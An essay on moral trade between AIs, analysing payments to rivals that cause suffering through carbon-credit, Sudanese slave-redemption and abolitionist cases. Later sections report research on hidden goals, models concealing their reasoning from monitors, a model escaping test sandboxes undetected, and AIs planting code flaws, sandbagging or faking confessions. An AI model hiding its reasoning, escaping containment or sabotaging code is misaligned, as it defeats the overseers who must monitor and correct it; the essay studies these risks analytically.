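Most people can't decide to start wanting animals to suffer, and they would find it hard to prove that they had, but an AI might be able to rewrite its own goals and let the buyer inspect the result. Will MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's essay on convergence and compromise with Fin Moorhouse, sees a major danger for moral trade in the possibility that groups could change themselves, or make binding commitments, so that they will produce things others think are bad unless the others pay. Adopting a surrogate goal also means changing what one wants, but a buyer does it to have less to lose.

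Changing goals is risky for the seller too. If nobody pays, a paperclip maximiser that now really wants suffering will spend resources on suffering that could have gone into paperclips. By its original standards, that is a waste. Suppose the change costs 50, the payment would be 300, and without payment the rival would waste 250 on suffering. If *p* is the probability of payment, the change is worth making only if

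300*p* − 250(1 − *p*) > 50,

which means that *p* must be above about 55 percent. If the rival could drop the goal as soon as the buyer refused, it would waste nothing, and a chance of payment above one in six would be enough. So rivals will adopt reversible goals more readily, but the buyer can get rid of those goals by refusing to pay. Permanent goals are a bigger gamble for the rival and much more dangerous for everyone else.

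A rival could reduce the risk to itself by building a separate AI with the harmful goal and a small budget, then making many copies of it. The economists Cowen and Tabarrok describe a similar problem with gun buybacks. Police in Washington, D.C., bought more than 6,000 guns between August 1999 and December 2000. Cowen and Tabarrok expect such a programme to leave the number of guns on the streets unchanged, because the United States has so many cheap guns that more could easily flow into the city. At a buyback in Oakland, gun dealers drove from Reno, Nevada, to sell the police more than 50 low-quality guns. Copies of an AI could be even easier to supply than guns.

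### Factories that made more waste

Some of the best evidence that paying to prevent harm can cause more of it comes from climate policy. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a carbon market that the Kyoto Protocol created, factories in developing countries could earn credits by destroying HFC-23. They sold the credits to polluters in rich countries, who could then emit more.

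These credits were very profitable. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that the equipment to destroy the gas costs about $13.6 million, plus about $35,000 a year to run. Each ton destroyed earned 11,700 credits, because scientists had estimated that a ton of HFC-23 causes as much warming as 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide. At €10 a credit, that would be €117,000 a ton. Factories could make up to five times as much profit from the credits as from the refrigerant, according to *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010), a briefing from the campaign group Carbon Market Watch.

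Michael Wara, an environmental law researcher at Stanford, questioned in 2007 whether the projects were achieving real reductions. Using data from registered projects, Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits than in periods when they could. Factories have some control over how much HFC-23 they produce. Munnings and colleagues note that it can exceed 4 percent of refrigerant output, while American factories have cut it to between 1.5 and 3 percent by improving their processes. According to Carbon Market Watch (2011), the CDM's board suspended the crediting rules in 2010 after an investigation found major loopholes.

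Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* describes a similar case in Russia under another Kyoto scheme. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that factories there produced much more waste HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another greenhouse gas, once they could earn credits for destroying them, without making correspondingly more of their useful products. At one plant, waste SF6 rose from 2 percent of useful SF6 output to 16.9 percent. Schneider estimated that the factories received 28 to 33 million extra credits. Kollmuss said in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’* that the researchers couldn't prove fraud and could only point to the timing.

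Munnings and colleagues are less critical of the CDM. They studied 12 projects in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013, and estimate that real reductions that earned no credit nearly cancelled out the credits that factories didn't deserve. Some missing credit was likely, partly because the rules put the warming effect of HFC-23 at 11,700 times that of carbon dioxide, while a later estimate put it at 14,800 times. Offsets are meant to leave total emissions unchanged, since each credit lets someone else emit a ton, and these projects had little effect on the total.

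This is compatible with Schneider's finding that factories made more gas when they could get paid for destroying it. It suggests that payments can encourage new harm while preventing enough existing harm to make up for it.

The factories wanted profit all along, and the credits gave them a reason to produce more of a harmful gas. Schneider's comparison suggests that they cut back when they couldn't earn credits, as Ord's reply requires. But the market had been issuing credits since 2006, so the buyers took about four years to act. Stopping payments also creates a risk that factories will release the gas again. The Öko-Institut (2014), a German research institute, looked at ways to prevent this and estimated that destroying the gas would cost less than €0.10 per ton of carbon dioxide equivalent.

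### Buying people out of slavery in Sudan

Beginning in the mid-1980s, during Sudan's civil war, government-backed militias from the Baggara tribes raided Dinka villages in the south and took women and children as slaves. Dinka families had long paid to get their relatives back, and in 1995 foreign Christian groups began paying too. Human Rights Watch's *Slavery and Slave Redemption in the Sudan* (2002) describes the fear that this money would encourage more raids.

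The economists Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger analysed the problem in a chapter of *Buying Freedom*, a collection edited by Appiah and Bunzl. Rogers and Swinnerton (2004) summarise Karlan and Krueger's model in *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves*. In the model, the price goes up when redeemers start buying people to free them. Slaveholders then buy fewer people, so fewer remain in slavery, but the higher price also leads raiders to capture more people.

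Cowen and Tabarrok illustrate this with invented numbers. At first, slaveholders buy 1,000 people a year at $15 each. Redeemers push the price up to $30, and slaveholders buy only 600. But raiders now capture 2,200 people. The redeemers free 1,600 of them, of whom 1,200 would never have been captured without the extra demand. The redeemers spend $48,000 and 400 fewer people stay in slavery, which works out to $120 for each of those 400.

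Bunzl, a philosopher, had been reluctant to donate because he feared that freeing one person might lead raiders to enslave several more. The economists persuaded him that if he freed ten people, raiders would capture no more than ten others and probably fewer (7.5 in Cowen and Tabarrok's example). But he points out that this argument assumes that enslaving two people for six months each is no worse than enslaving one person for a year. That is hard to accept if the worst violence happens at capture. In Sudan, raiders often killed the men of a village, burned it down, and beat or raped the women and children they took.

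The model is also too optimistic when applied to AIs. Redemption reduces slavery in the model because redeemers outbid slaveholders, who then buy fewer people. An aligned AI paying a rival to stop causing suffering usually has no competing buyer to outbid. The rising cost of raids also limits how many more people raiders will capture, whereas a harmful goal may take very few resources to copy.

Rogers and Swinnerton add the time that raiders need to find a buyer. Redeemers shorten the wait, which makes raiding more profitable even if the price stays the same. In their model, too, redemption frees more people than it causes raiders to capture. But the model contradicts defenders of redemption who had treated a steady price as evidence that it does no harm. Jok Madut Jok reported that the price in Sudan stayed at around $50 after the foreigners arrived. But Human Rights Watch heard complaints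 from families that foreigners were driving the price up, and Cowen and Tabarrok say the patchy data show an early rise followed by a fall.

It is equally unclear how the number of raids changed. Christian Solidarity International, one of the main groups of redeemers, said that raids had decreased since 1998 while it was freeing more people. But Human Rights Watch points out that in 1999 the southern rebels began giving automatic weapons to young men guarding cattle, which made raiding more dangerous. Almost nobody kept systematic records, and middlemen sometimes presented people who had never been enslaved. The *Slavery Report* by iAbolish, an anti-slavery campaign, cites an American government estimate that raiders had abducted between 14,000 and 200,000 people. It says that the raids are believed to have stopped by 2002, as peace talks began.

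In 1999, Human Rights Watch warned that raiders who came mainly for cattle might make abduction their main purpose if foreigners kept paying. It neither condoned nor condemned the purchases at the time, but by 2002 it opposed them. Its warning is close to the worry about rivals adopting harmful goals, but nobody has shown that it came true. The raids began about ten years before the foreign buyers arrived, so foreign money can't have started them. Alex de Waal, in *Exploiting Slavery*, blames economic decay in rural western Sudan and the government's military policies. Payments could still have worsened or prolonged the raids.

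### Paying only for older goals

An aligned AI could refuse to pay for any goal that a rival adopted after payment became foreseeable. In the earlier example, it would pay only the original ten rivals, at a cost of 3,000 a year, and the other forty would gain nothing by copying them.

Choosing the cut-off date is difficult. If the aligned AI uses the date of its first offer, rivals that saw the offer coming will already have changed their goals. A rival AI might have learned about moral trade from its training data long before anyone offered to pay it. Munnings and colleagues describe the same problem in carbon markets, where a factory can earn more credits later by emitting more during the period that regulators use to set its baseline.

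A cut-off also excludes rivals that later begin to cause suffering for reasons of their own. If ten of these appeared, the aligned AI would pay 3,000 to the original rivals and lose 10,000 from the suffering caused by the new ones, a total of 13,000. Without a cut-off, it might have to pay all sixty rivals, which would cost 18,000. With these figures, the cut-off is the better policy as long as there are fewer than 15 latecomers.

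The aligned AI also has to convince its rivals that it will stick to the rule. Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's paper of the same name, explains why this is hard. In his model, a developer decides whether to build a polluting factory, and the CDM's board then decides whether to give it credits for polluting less. Even if the board knows that the developer is building the factory only to get credits, once the factory is running it would rather pay for a cleaner factory than put up with a dirty one. The developer knows this, so announcing that the board will refuse makes no difference. An aligned AI would face the same choice, between paying 300 and losing 1,000, if a rival adopted a permanent goal after the cut-off.

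Calel argues that repeating this game wouldn't help, because if the developer always builds, the board's best response is always to pay. This seems too pessimistic, since he also says that each round would probably involve a different developer. Suppose one potential adopter appears each year and could cause harm for that year only. It adopts the harmful goal if the aligned AI has ever paid a late claim, but not otherwise. Refusing a late claim then leaves the aligned AI 700 worse off this year but 300 better off in every later year. Refusing is worthwhile if the aligned AI values next year's gains at more than 70 percent of this year's. But if rivals expect it to give in regardless of what it has done before, refusing won't deter them, and Calel's result still holds.

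An aligned AI might be able to solve this problem by handing its budget to a program that can't pay late claims and letting its rivals inspect the code. But if a rival adopted the goal anyway, perhaps by mistake or because it had made its own commitment first, the aligned AI would have to let the suffering happen.

### Capping the claims

A binding cap would protect the aligned AI's budget, but it might not prevent much harm. Suppose the AI commits to spending no more than 3,000 a year, enough to pay ten rivals 300 each. If it chose ten at random from fifty, each would have a one-in-five chance of getting 300, worth 60 on average. Adopting the goal costs only 50, so all forty newcomers might still adopt it. Forty rivals would then go unpaid, and if their goals were permanent, they would cause a loss of 40,000 a year.

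Dividing the 3,000 equally would also give each rival 60, too little to stop an original rival that would lose, say, 200 by switching to painless methods. A cap works only if it gives the original rivals priority.

The aligned AI could instead reduce the profit on each claim. Schneider proposed giving factories credits for only part of the HFC-23 they destroyed. Destroying it cost so little that a small share of the credits could have covered the expense. Calel doubts that the board could commit to paying less. If it can't, he prefers another of Schneider's proposals, paying for such reductions directly through an international fund.

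Paying only for costs works best if an inspector can check them, as with the price of an incinerator. It works less well if the rival has adopted a real desire for suffering. Suppose the rival now values the suffering at 200. By its new values, a payment of 200 only compensates it for forgoing the suffering. But by its original values the whole 200 is profit, so it still had a reason to adopt the desire.

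### Equal terms for harmless rivals

The aligned AI could remove the advantage of having a harmful goal by offering the same money to rivals without one. Paying 300 to each of the fifty rivals would cost 15,000, the same as if the forty without the goal had adopted it. But those forty would have no reason to adopt it, so if the payments stopped, the loss would be 10,000 a year instead of 50,000. Paying every rival would also partly answer the complaint that harmful rivals don't deserve special rewards.

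Harmless rivals would need less. Since adopting the goal costs 50, paying each of them 250 to stay harmless would leave them nothing to gain by changing. The total would still be 13,000, more than the 10,000 the aligned AI would lose by paying nobody. The policy makes sense only if adopting the goal costs more than 125, because the aligned AI could then pay each harmless rival less than 175 and keep the total below 10,000.

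The policy would be cheaper if the harmless rivals gave something in return. If each did work worth 200 for its payment of 250, the net cost would be 50 each, or 5,000 for the whole policy. The wages that Forethought proposes for AIs could have a similar effect, as long as an AI lost its job if it adopted a harmful goal.

Rogers and Swinnerton similarly suggest paying the Baggara in Sudan not to raid. If the money went to the whole group, nobody would have to start raiding to qualify. The Baggara had sometimes agreed to stop raiding if their cattle could use Dinka pastures and rivers in the dry season. Human Rights Watch feared that money from foreign redeemers could undermine those agreements.

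With AIs, the buyer would also have to decide who counts as a separate rival. If it paid each AI the same amount, a rival could collect more by copying itself. The buyer could prevent this by basing payments on the resources each rival controlled at a fixed date, so that copies would have to share the original payment.

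## Feigned goals and how a buyer could detect them

A rival that wants the payments can keep its goals and falsely claim that it plans to cause suffering unless someone pays. To avoid paying such a rival, the aligned AI needs what Ord calls counterfactual trust, which is confidence that the other side would have acted differently without the deal.

### Counterfactual trust

Victoria has to trust that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway, and Paul has to trust that Victoria wouldn't have raised her donations to 1 percent anyway. It's hard for them to be sure even about themselves. Paul may be fairly certain he wouldn't have become a vegetarian this year, but less certain about later years. Ord adds that the problem could be worse if people knew that Paul was interested in moral trade, and if many such trades involved giving up meat.

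This problem rarely comes up in shopping, because a greengrocer almost certainly wouldn't have given you the vegetables for nothing. But friends want to help each other and might have done so for free.

A contract can support factual trust by penalising anyone who breaks a promise, but Ord thinks contract law cannot supply counterfactual trust. Paul could keep every term of the deal and still have taken Victoria's money for something he was going to do anyway. No court can observe what he would have eaten without the deal. Dealing with each other over a long period helps with factual trust but makes counterfactual trust harder, because it is difficult to predict what someone would otherwise have been doing many years from now.

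Ord expects the least trouble when a deal covers a short period, such as a year, and the parties are friends or have a known moral character, so each can believe the other's sincere account. An aligned AI could insist on short deals, and its rival, though not a friend, might still be honest. Ord notes that a rigid rule against lying could make someone a better trading partner, and a rival that verifiably followed such a rule could tell the buyer what it would have done without the deal.

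### Pretending and exaggerating

Suppose that in the earlier example, the ten rivals cause real suffering but the forty newcomers only pretend to have the harmful goal. The aligned AI still pays all fifty 300 each, or 15,000 a year. If it stops paying, the pretenders do nothing, so its loss returns to 10,000 instead of rising to 50,000. Feigned goals waste payments but, unlike adopted ones, don't create harm that can continue after the payments end.

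If the aligned AI could pick out the ten real cases, it would pay only 3,000. So it could spend up to 140 a year checking each of the fifty rivals and do no worse than if it paid nobody.

A rival that exaggerates really would cause the suffering, but it claims to want it more than it does. A manufacturer whose painless method costs 200 might say it costs 800. If the aligned AI would pay up to 1,000 and they split the apparent gain equally, the price rises from 600 to 900. The aligned AI is still 100 better off than with no deal, because the suffering it prevents is real.

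Offering less money helps against exaggeration but can make the problem of pretenders worse. At a price of 300, a manufacturer gains 100 after paying for the painless method, while a pretender gains almost all of the 300 because it gives up nothing. If the aligned AI cuts its offer to 190, only the pretenders accept. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the used car market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay the full price of a good one, so the owners of good cars stop selling.

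### Misreporting preferences

Nash assumed that each party knew the other's preferences. In 1979, the economists Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian studied what happens if the parties report their own preferences and an arbitrator then applies the Nash solution. In their simplest case, two parties divide a single resource, each always wants more, and each gets nothing if they don't agree. They can misreport how much they value each extra unit, but can't claim that extra units become more valuable as they get more. Crawford and Varian proved that each party does best by claiming to value every unit equally, whatever the other reports.

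Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. A has diminishing returns and values *x* units at √*x*, while B values every unit equally. If both tell the truth, the arbitrator chooses the *x* that maximises √*x*(100 − *x*), which gives A about 33 units. If A falsely claims to value every unit equally too, the arbitrator maximises *x*(100 − *x*), and A gets 50.

So a rival with modest wants has a reason to pretend that it never has enough. In this example, the lie changes who gets what but wastes nothing, because A and B still divide all 100 units. That result depends on A and B agreeing about the default. A rival that offers restraint in exchange for something can lie about the default itself, and then a bargain may fail completely.

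### Good deals that fall through

Suppose the aligned AI would pay up to 1,000 but says 700, and the manufacturer would accept 200 but says 800. Both would gain from a deal, but no price satisfies both claims. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no set of bargaining rules can completely solve this problem.

Their theorem covers one seller, one buyer and a single item. Both traders are risk-neutral, and each knows its own valuation but only the probabilities of the other's. The two valuations are independent and can lie anywhere within ranges that overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile. If both take part voluntarily and nobody else adds money, no procedure can secure every worthwhile trade.

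For example, suppose that the most the aligned AI would pay and the least the rival would accept are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000. A worthwhile deal exists half the time, but even under the best possible rules, they make a deal only if the aligned AI's limit is at least 250 above the rival's. If the AI would pay up to 600 and the rival would accept 400, they make no deal and the suffering goes ahead.

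Deals then happen in about 28 percent of cases instead of 50. The deals that fail are the least valuable, so the parties still get about 84 percent of the possible gains. To make every worthwhile deal happen, an outsider would have to contribute an average of about 167 per case, which is as much as the average possible gain.

The theorem doesn't apply if everyone knows that a deal is worthwhile. If painless methods never cost a rival more than 250 and the aligned AI is always willing to pay at least 600, both would accept a fixed price of 300. Such limits may be realistic for manufacturers, but less so for sadists, who could place almost any value on suffering.

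A fixed price doesn't solve the problem of feigned goals, though. The theorem assumes that the seller has something to sell and that only the valuations are uncertain. An aligned AI must also find out whether its payment will prevent any suffering.

### Asking for proof

If the aligned AI pays only rivals that have already caused suffering, pretenders may cause suffering to qualify. Suppose it plans to pay nobody for a year, lose 10,000, and then make deals with the ten rivals that did harm. Pretenders can predict this, and if a year of causing suffering costs a pretender 50, it will do so to qualify for 300 a year afterwards. All forty pretenders might then do harm, adding 40,000 to the aligned AI's loss. A smaller demonstration would do less damage but would also cost pretenders less.

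A costly signal that hurts nobody would be better. The economist Michael Spence showed in the 1970s how such signals can separate people who have a quality from people who only claim to have it, if the signal costs the second group more. An ordinary application fee of 150 would do the opposite here, because it would drive away the manufacturers, who gain only 100 from a deal, and leave the pretenders. If the buyer makes a single year's payment of 300, a useful signal would have to cost a manufacturer less than 100 and a pretender more than 300.

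Owning a working paperclip factory might be a signal that an agent's goal is real, because a real manufacturer already has one and profits from it, while a pretender would have to build one. But if the buyer's payments last for many years, building the factory could be worthwhile, and the pretender would then be able to cause the suffering it had been lying about.

The aligned AI could also offer a payment that only a rival with the claimed goal would want. If a rival says it wants paperclips, the AI could offer paperclips instead of energy. A rival that actually wanted staples would have little use for the paperclips unless it could sell them or melt them down. This test can't expose a real paperclip maker that falsely claims its process is painful.

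Records from before anyone offered to pay are harder to fake. A rival that ran a process that causes pain for decades, with no thought of payment, was not pretending then. But the rival may control its own records and be able to alter them, and even accurate records don't prove what it would have done next, since it may have been about to stop anyway.

Another option is to refuse some claims at random and watch what happens. If the aligned AI refused ten of the fifty, about two of those ten would be real, and refusing them would cause a loss of 2,000. If nothing happened after the other eight refusals, the AI would learn that roughly four in five claims were false, but not which of the remaining forty to reject.

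It could threaten to cut off every refused rival that did no harm, but a pretender could keep up the act by spending 50 to cause some. If the AI refuses a share *r* of claims, a pretender that follows through expects

300(1 − *r*) − 50*r*,

which is positive unless the AI refuses more than six claims in seven. Random refusal also means letting some victims suffer to get information, even when the AI could have paid to protect them.

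### Forest carbon credits

Forest carbon markets are evidence of what happens when a buyer relies on the seller's account of the default. Under a scheme called REDD+, projects protect tropical forests and earn a credit for each ton of carbon dioxide they keep out of the atmosphere. Developers predict how much forest would be lost without their project, and the project earns credits for the difference between this baseline and the actual loss.

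*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) tested the baselines of 27 projects in six countries. It compared each site with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of unprotected areas that had faced similar pressures and lost forest at a similar rate before the project began. Later forest loss in those areas gave an estimate of what would have happened at the site without the project.

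Of the 26 sites with good enough matches, only six showed evidence that the project had reduced deforestation, and the reductions were generally smaller than the developers claimed. Eighteen projects had published enough data to compare credits. By their own baselines, they could have generated up to 89 million credits by 2020. The synthetic controls supported only 5.5 million, or 6.2 percent. These figures come from a preprint. The version published in Science, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (2023), also found that most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation.

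Verra, which certified the projects, hosts *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)*, which calls the study's conclusions "patently unreliable and doubtful at best". One of its objections is that the study covered only a small part of the 93 registered projects.

Larger studies have since found more real conservation, but also a lot of overclaiming. In a 2025 Science paper, Tang and colleagues studied 52 projects. According to iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre where one of them works, about a third of the project units had significantly less deforestation than their controls. But evidence of avoided deforestation supported only about one in eight tradable credits.

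*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combines six independent evaluations of 44 projects. It finds that 36 reduced deforestation, though the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. Together, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent estimates supported. Nine projects that issued many credits accounted for much of the excess, according to the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*.

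Part of the problem was the choice of comparison areas. One project in Peru took an average of 25.5 hours to reach, but its comparison area, just outside the boundary, took 13.8 hours. The comparison area was also less forested. In the 17 projects with mapped comparison areas, those areas tended to be easier to reach and less forested than the projects.

Defenders of the credits argue that outside researchers miss local threats, such as land disputes, that may have led a project to choose its site. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*. The 23 projects they could compare had claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as the researchers estimated. How easily people could reach a site was the strongest known influence on where projects were and how much forest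 they lost. Even if some unknown influence were just as strong, 13 of the 23 projects would still have claimed too much. If it were three times as strong, six would still have done so.

West and colleagues suggest that some developers made poor forecasts, that baselines stayed fixed for ten years while conditions changed, and that other developers may have inflated their baselines to sell more credits. Their method can't separate these explanations, so the results don't prove that the sellers lied. But a buyer can lose as much money from an honest mistake about the default as from a lie.

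An aligned AI would have a stronger reason to check what it is buying than many companies that buy credits. A company can use a worthless credit to claim that it has offset its emissions, but the aligned AI wants the suffering to stop. The AI could also wait and set the baseline afterwards, as Swinfield and colleagues recommend for forests. However, forest researchers can compare a project with many similar pieces of land, while a powerful rival may have no close equivalent. If there are similar rivals, a seller might secretly make their factories more harmful to raise its own baseline. West and colleagues warn that developers could degrade comparison forests for the same reason.

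### Reading an AI's goals

A buyer might be able to inspect a rival AI to find out whether its goals are real, whereas nobody can inspect a forest to find out whether its owner would have cut it down. Even an unreliable inspection would help. Suppose an inspector judges each of the fifty rivals correctly 90 percent of the time. On average, the aligned AI pays nine real cases and four pretenders, which costs 3,900, and turns away one real case, which costs 1,000. The total loss of 4,900 is less than half of what it would lose by paying nobody. If inspection costs nothing, it beats paying nobody at any accuracy above about 63 percent.

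*AuditBench* (2026) tests how well current methods can find goals that a model is hiding. Researchers trained hidden behaviours into 56 language models, and an AI agent tried to identify those behaviours. The agent did best with tools that study a model only through its answers, especially tools that use other models to write varied prompts. Tools for examining a model's internal workings sometimes helped. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent much. The agent had more trouble with models that had learned their behaviour from demonstrations than with those that had learned it from invented documents, and training models more thoroughly not to confess made detection harder still.

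A real rival's goals may be harder to identify than those of these models. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) points out that audits usually check for a single known goal or use a predefined list of values. The aligned AI would have to discover what the rival wants without knowing what to look for. If the rival were pretending, it would also be displaying a false goal, and detecting that is a different problem from finding a hidden one.

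Another source of evidence is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that this evidence is becoming less dependable. Developers often use one AI to review another's actions and written reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make such review possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

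According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The previous best among the tested models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to, though this was still hard for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words.

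AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can do. A monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. This was a prerelease version with its safeguards turned off, and the 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught almost all escapes that required the most complicated steps.

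Researchers at OpenAI expect written reasoning to become harder to use for monitoring. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models can do more without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can give it more control over what its reasoning reveals.

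These results measure concealment, so they are only indirect evidence about feigned goals. But a model that can keep its real plans out of its reasoning may also be able to write convincing reasoning for a goal it doesn't have. An inspector who wants to know what a rival would really do will probably need evidence other than what the rival writes.

### Inspection between superintelligences

A superintelligent inspector might understand a rival's internal workings much better than people understand current models. But an equally capable rival could design itself to mislead the inspector, and we can't tell from today's tests which would succeed.

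A seller with a real claim wants the buyer to confirm it. If all ten real rivals opened their code to inspection, the aligned AI could refuse to pay anyone who kept theirs closed. This works only if a real rival loses less from inspection than the 100 it gains from the deal. If it would lose 150 by exposing its weaknesses, it will refuse inspection too. The two sides might reduce that loss by jointly building an inspector that reports only whether the claim is true and deletes everything else it learned.

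If the aligned AI had the rival's code, it could also run a copy of the rival in a simulated world where nobody will ever trade with it. If the copy caused no suffering there, the original would probably be pretending to want suffering. But a copy that suspected a test might cause suffering to help the original get a trade. The simulation would also have to avoid creating real victims.

Better inspection could make matters worse if it reveals only what a rival wants now. A rival that can no longer fake a goal might spend 50 to adopt it for real. The buyer therefore needs to know when and why the rival acquired its goal, perhaps from old versions of its code stored where the rival couldn't alter them.

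### When an aligned AI pretends to be misaligned

Developers who pay AIs to reveal harmful goals may also encounter feigned ones. An aligned AI might falsely confess to being misaligned because it wants money for a good cause, or because it thinks its developers want a confession. It may risk retraining or shutdown by confessing, but unlike a misaligned AI that tells the truth, it doesn't give up a chance to pursue harmful goals in secret.

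Suppose 10 of 100 AIs are misaligned, and an offer persuades six of them to confess. If the offer also persuades 18 of the 90 aligned AIs to confess falsely, only a quarter of the confessions are true. A company that believed them all might scrap 18 aligned systems. If it discovered the mistake, it might ignore the next real confession.

The company could pay for evidence instead. A misaligned AI might point out flaws it had secretly put in the company's code, or demonstrate an ability it had hidden by deliberately doing badly on tests. A phrase that made the AI's copies misbehave would be more ambiguous, because it might be a secret signal for a rebellion or a trick the AI had invented to get paid. An aligned AI could also plant a flaw in order to reveal it later, so sabotage from before the company announced the offer would be more convincing.

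If the company pays more for a confession of misalignment than for a denial, an aligned AI has a reason to confess falsely. Paying the same for both would remove that reason, but a misaligned AI could then collect the money by claiming to be aligned and keep its plans secret. The company therefore has to pay more for confessions to get true ones, even though this also encourages false ones.

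## Moral objections to trading with a harmful agent

Suppose the aligned AI has confirmed that its rival's harmful goal is real, that the rival didn't adopt it to get money, and that giving the rival 300 units will make it stop. The deal would work, but some people would still think it wrong.

### What three ethical traditions can accept

Ord argues that all three main branches of moral philosophy can accommodate moral trade. It suits consequentialists best, because they judge acts by their results and usually don't mind who brings about a good result.

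Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even if they lead to better results, so a deontologist can't agree to do something she thinks is forbidden as her side of a trade. She may also care much more about her own diet than about her trading partner's. But if she avoids meat because it is wrong to make animals suffer, Ord expects her to care at least a little whether other people make them suffer. Someone might object that a good deed done only for the sake of a trade has no moral worth. Ord replies that persuading someone to do it may still have worth, and that society often gives people selfish reasons to behave well, such as the threat of jail for murder.

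Virtue ethicists care about character, and a vegetarian who acts from compassion may not think it equally compassionate to bargain with a friend over what the friend eats. Ord responds with Aristotle's idea that people become virtuous through practice.

These arguments become weaker when the seller is much worse than a meat-eater. Jail gives a would-be murderer a selfish reason to hold back, but a deontologist could approve of punishing murderers and still object to paying someone an annual fee not to kill. The argument about practising virtue is also weaker, because a sadistic AI with fixed goals could hold back for a million years without becoming kinder. Ord considers only how a trade might improve the seller's character, but it might also worsen the buyer's. A buyer that negotiates every year over the price of preventing torture might come to see torture as an ordinary expense.

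Consequentialists have a different problem. In a footnote, Ord says that most forms of consequentialism would tell them to break a deal if nothing enforces it and no reputation is at stake. The reason to break a deal could be very strong when the other party is a sadist. Suppose the sadist has kept its side, and the aligned AI still owes it 300, which the sadist would spend on new harm worth 600. By refusing to pay, the aligned AI would keep the 300 and prevent the harm, saving 900 in total. A rival that foresees this won't trust a consequentialist buyer without enforcement. It might trust a buyer with a strict rule about keeping promises, if such a buyer were willing to deal with it.

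### Complicity

In 1846, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, was lecturing in Britain. Under American law he still belonged to Hugh Auld, who could have him seized if he went home to his family. British friends paid Auld £150 to give up his claim. Many abolitionists were appalled. They argued that nobody can own a person, so Auld had nothing to sell, and that paying him implied that he did.

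Douglass replied in a letter to a newspaper editor, *Frederick Douglass John Hardinge Veitch, January 22, 1847*. He agreed that buying him would have been wrong if the purpose had been to keep him as a slave or to compensate Auld for the loss of rightful property, or if the sale had required accepting Auld's right to own him. His friends had done none of this, and their first letter to Auld had denied that Auld had any right to the money. Douglass compared them to a merchant sailor who gives a pirate his purse to save his life. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, who also contributed to the purchase, insisted in *The Ransom of Douglass* (1847) that he still held to the movement's 1833 declaration against property in human beings.

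An aligned AI could likewise pay a rival while denying that the rival has any right to cause suffering. That would answer the charge that the AI endorses what the rival does. But a payment can help the rival cause more suffering, however strongly the AI disapproves. Douglass doesn't say in his letter what Auld might do with the £150. The newspaper's editor added a note that freeing a slave in Maryland didn't lead to the enslavement of someone else, because the foreign slave trade was illegal.

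The same may not be true of an aligned AI. In an earlier example, its payment funded new harm worth 300, but the AI still gained 400 overall. A critic could object that this sum gives harm the AI helped pay for the same weight as harm it merely failed to prevent. If the harm it helped pay for counts double, the AI gains only 100. If that harm counts triple, the AI loses 200.

It seems reasonable to give extra weight to harm that a payment funds, and to pay in whatever form funds the least harm. Some people would object that no amount of good can justify funding any harm, but under that rule the aligned AI could hardly trade with anyone, since even a payment in finished paperclips frees resources for other uses. Douglass pointed out that people in Britain bought corn, which carried a tax he thought wicked, and that nobody accused them of supporting the tax.

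### Commitments without a price

The philosopher Bernard Williams raised the problem of integrity in a 1973 critique of utilitarianism. In one of his stories, a traveller called Jim meets a captain who is about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots the other one. In another, George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is considering a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought that utilitarians were probably right that Jim should shoot, but wrong that George should take the job. He also objected to their reasoning in both cases, because they weigh a person's deepest commitments like any other preferences, so what that person ought to do can depend on the plans of someone like the captain.

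An aligned AI that traded whenever the expected benefits outweighed the resources it gave up would be in a similar position. The crueller a rival's plans, the more of the AI's resources the rival could obtain, leaving less for the AI's own projects. The AI might therefore refuse to bargain over torture on any terms.

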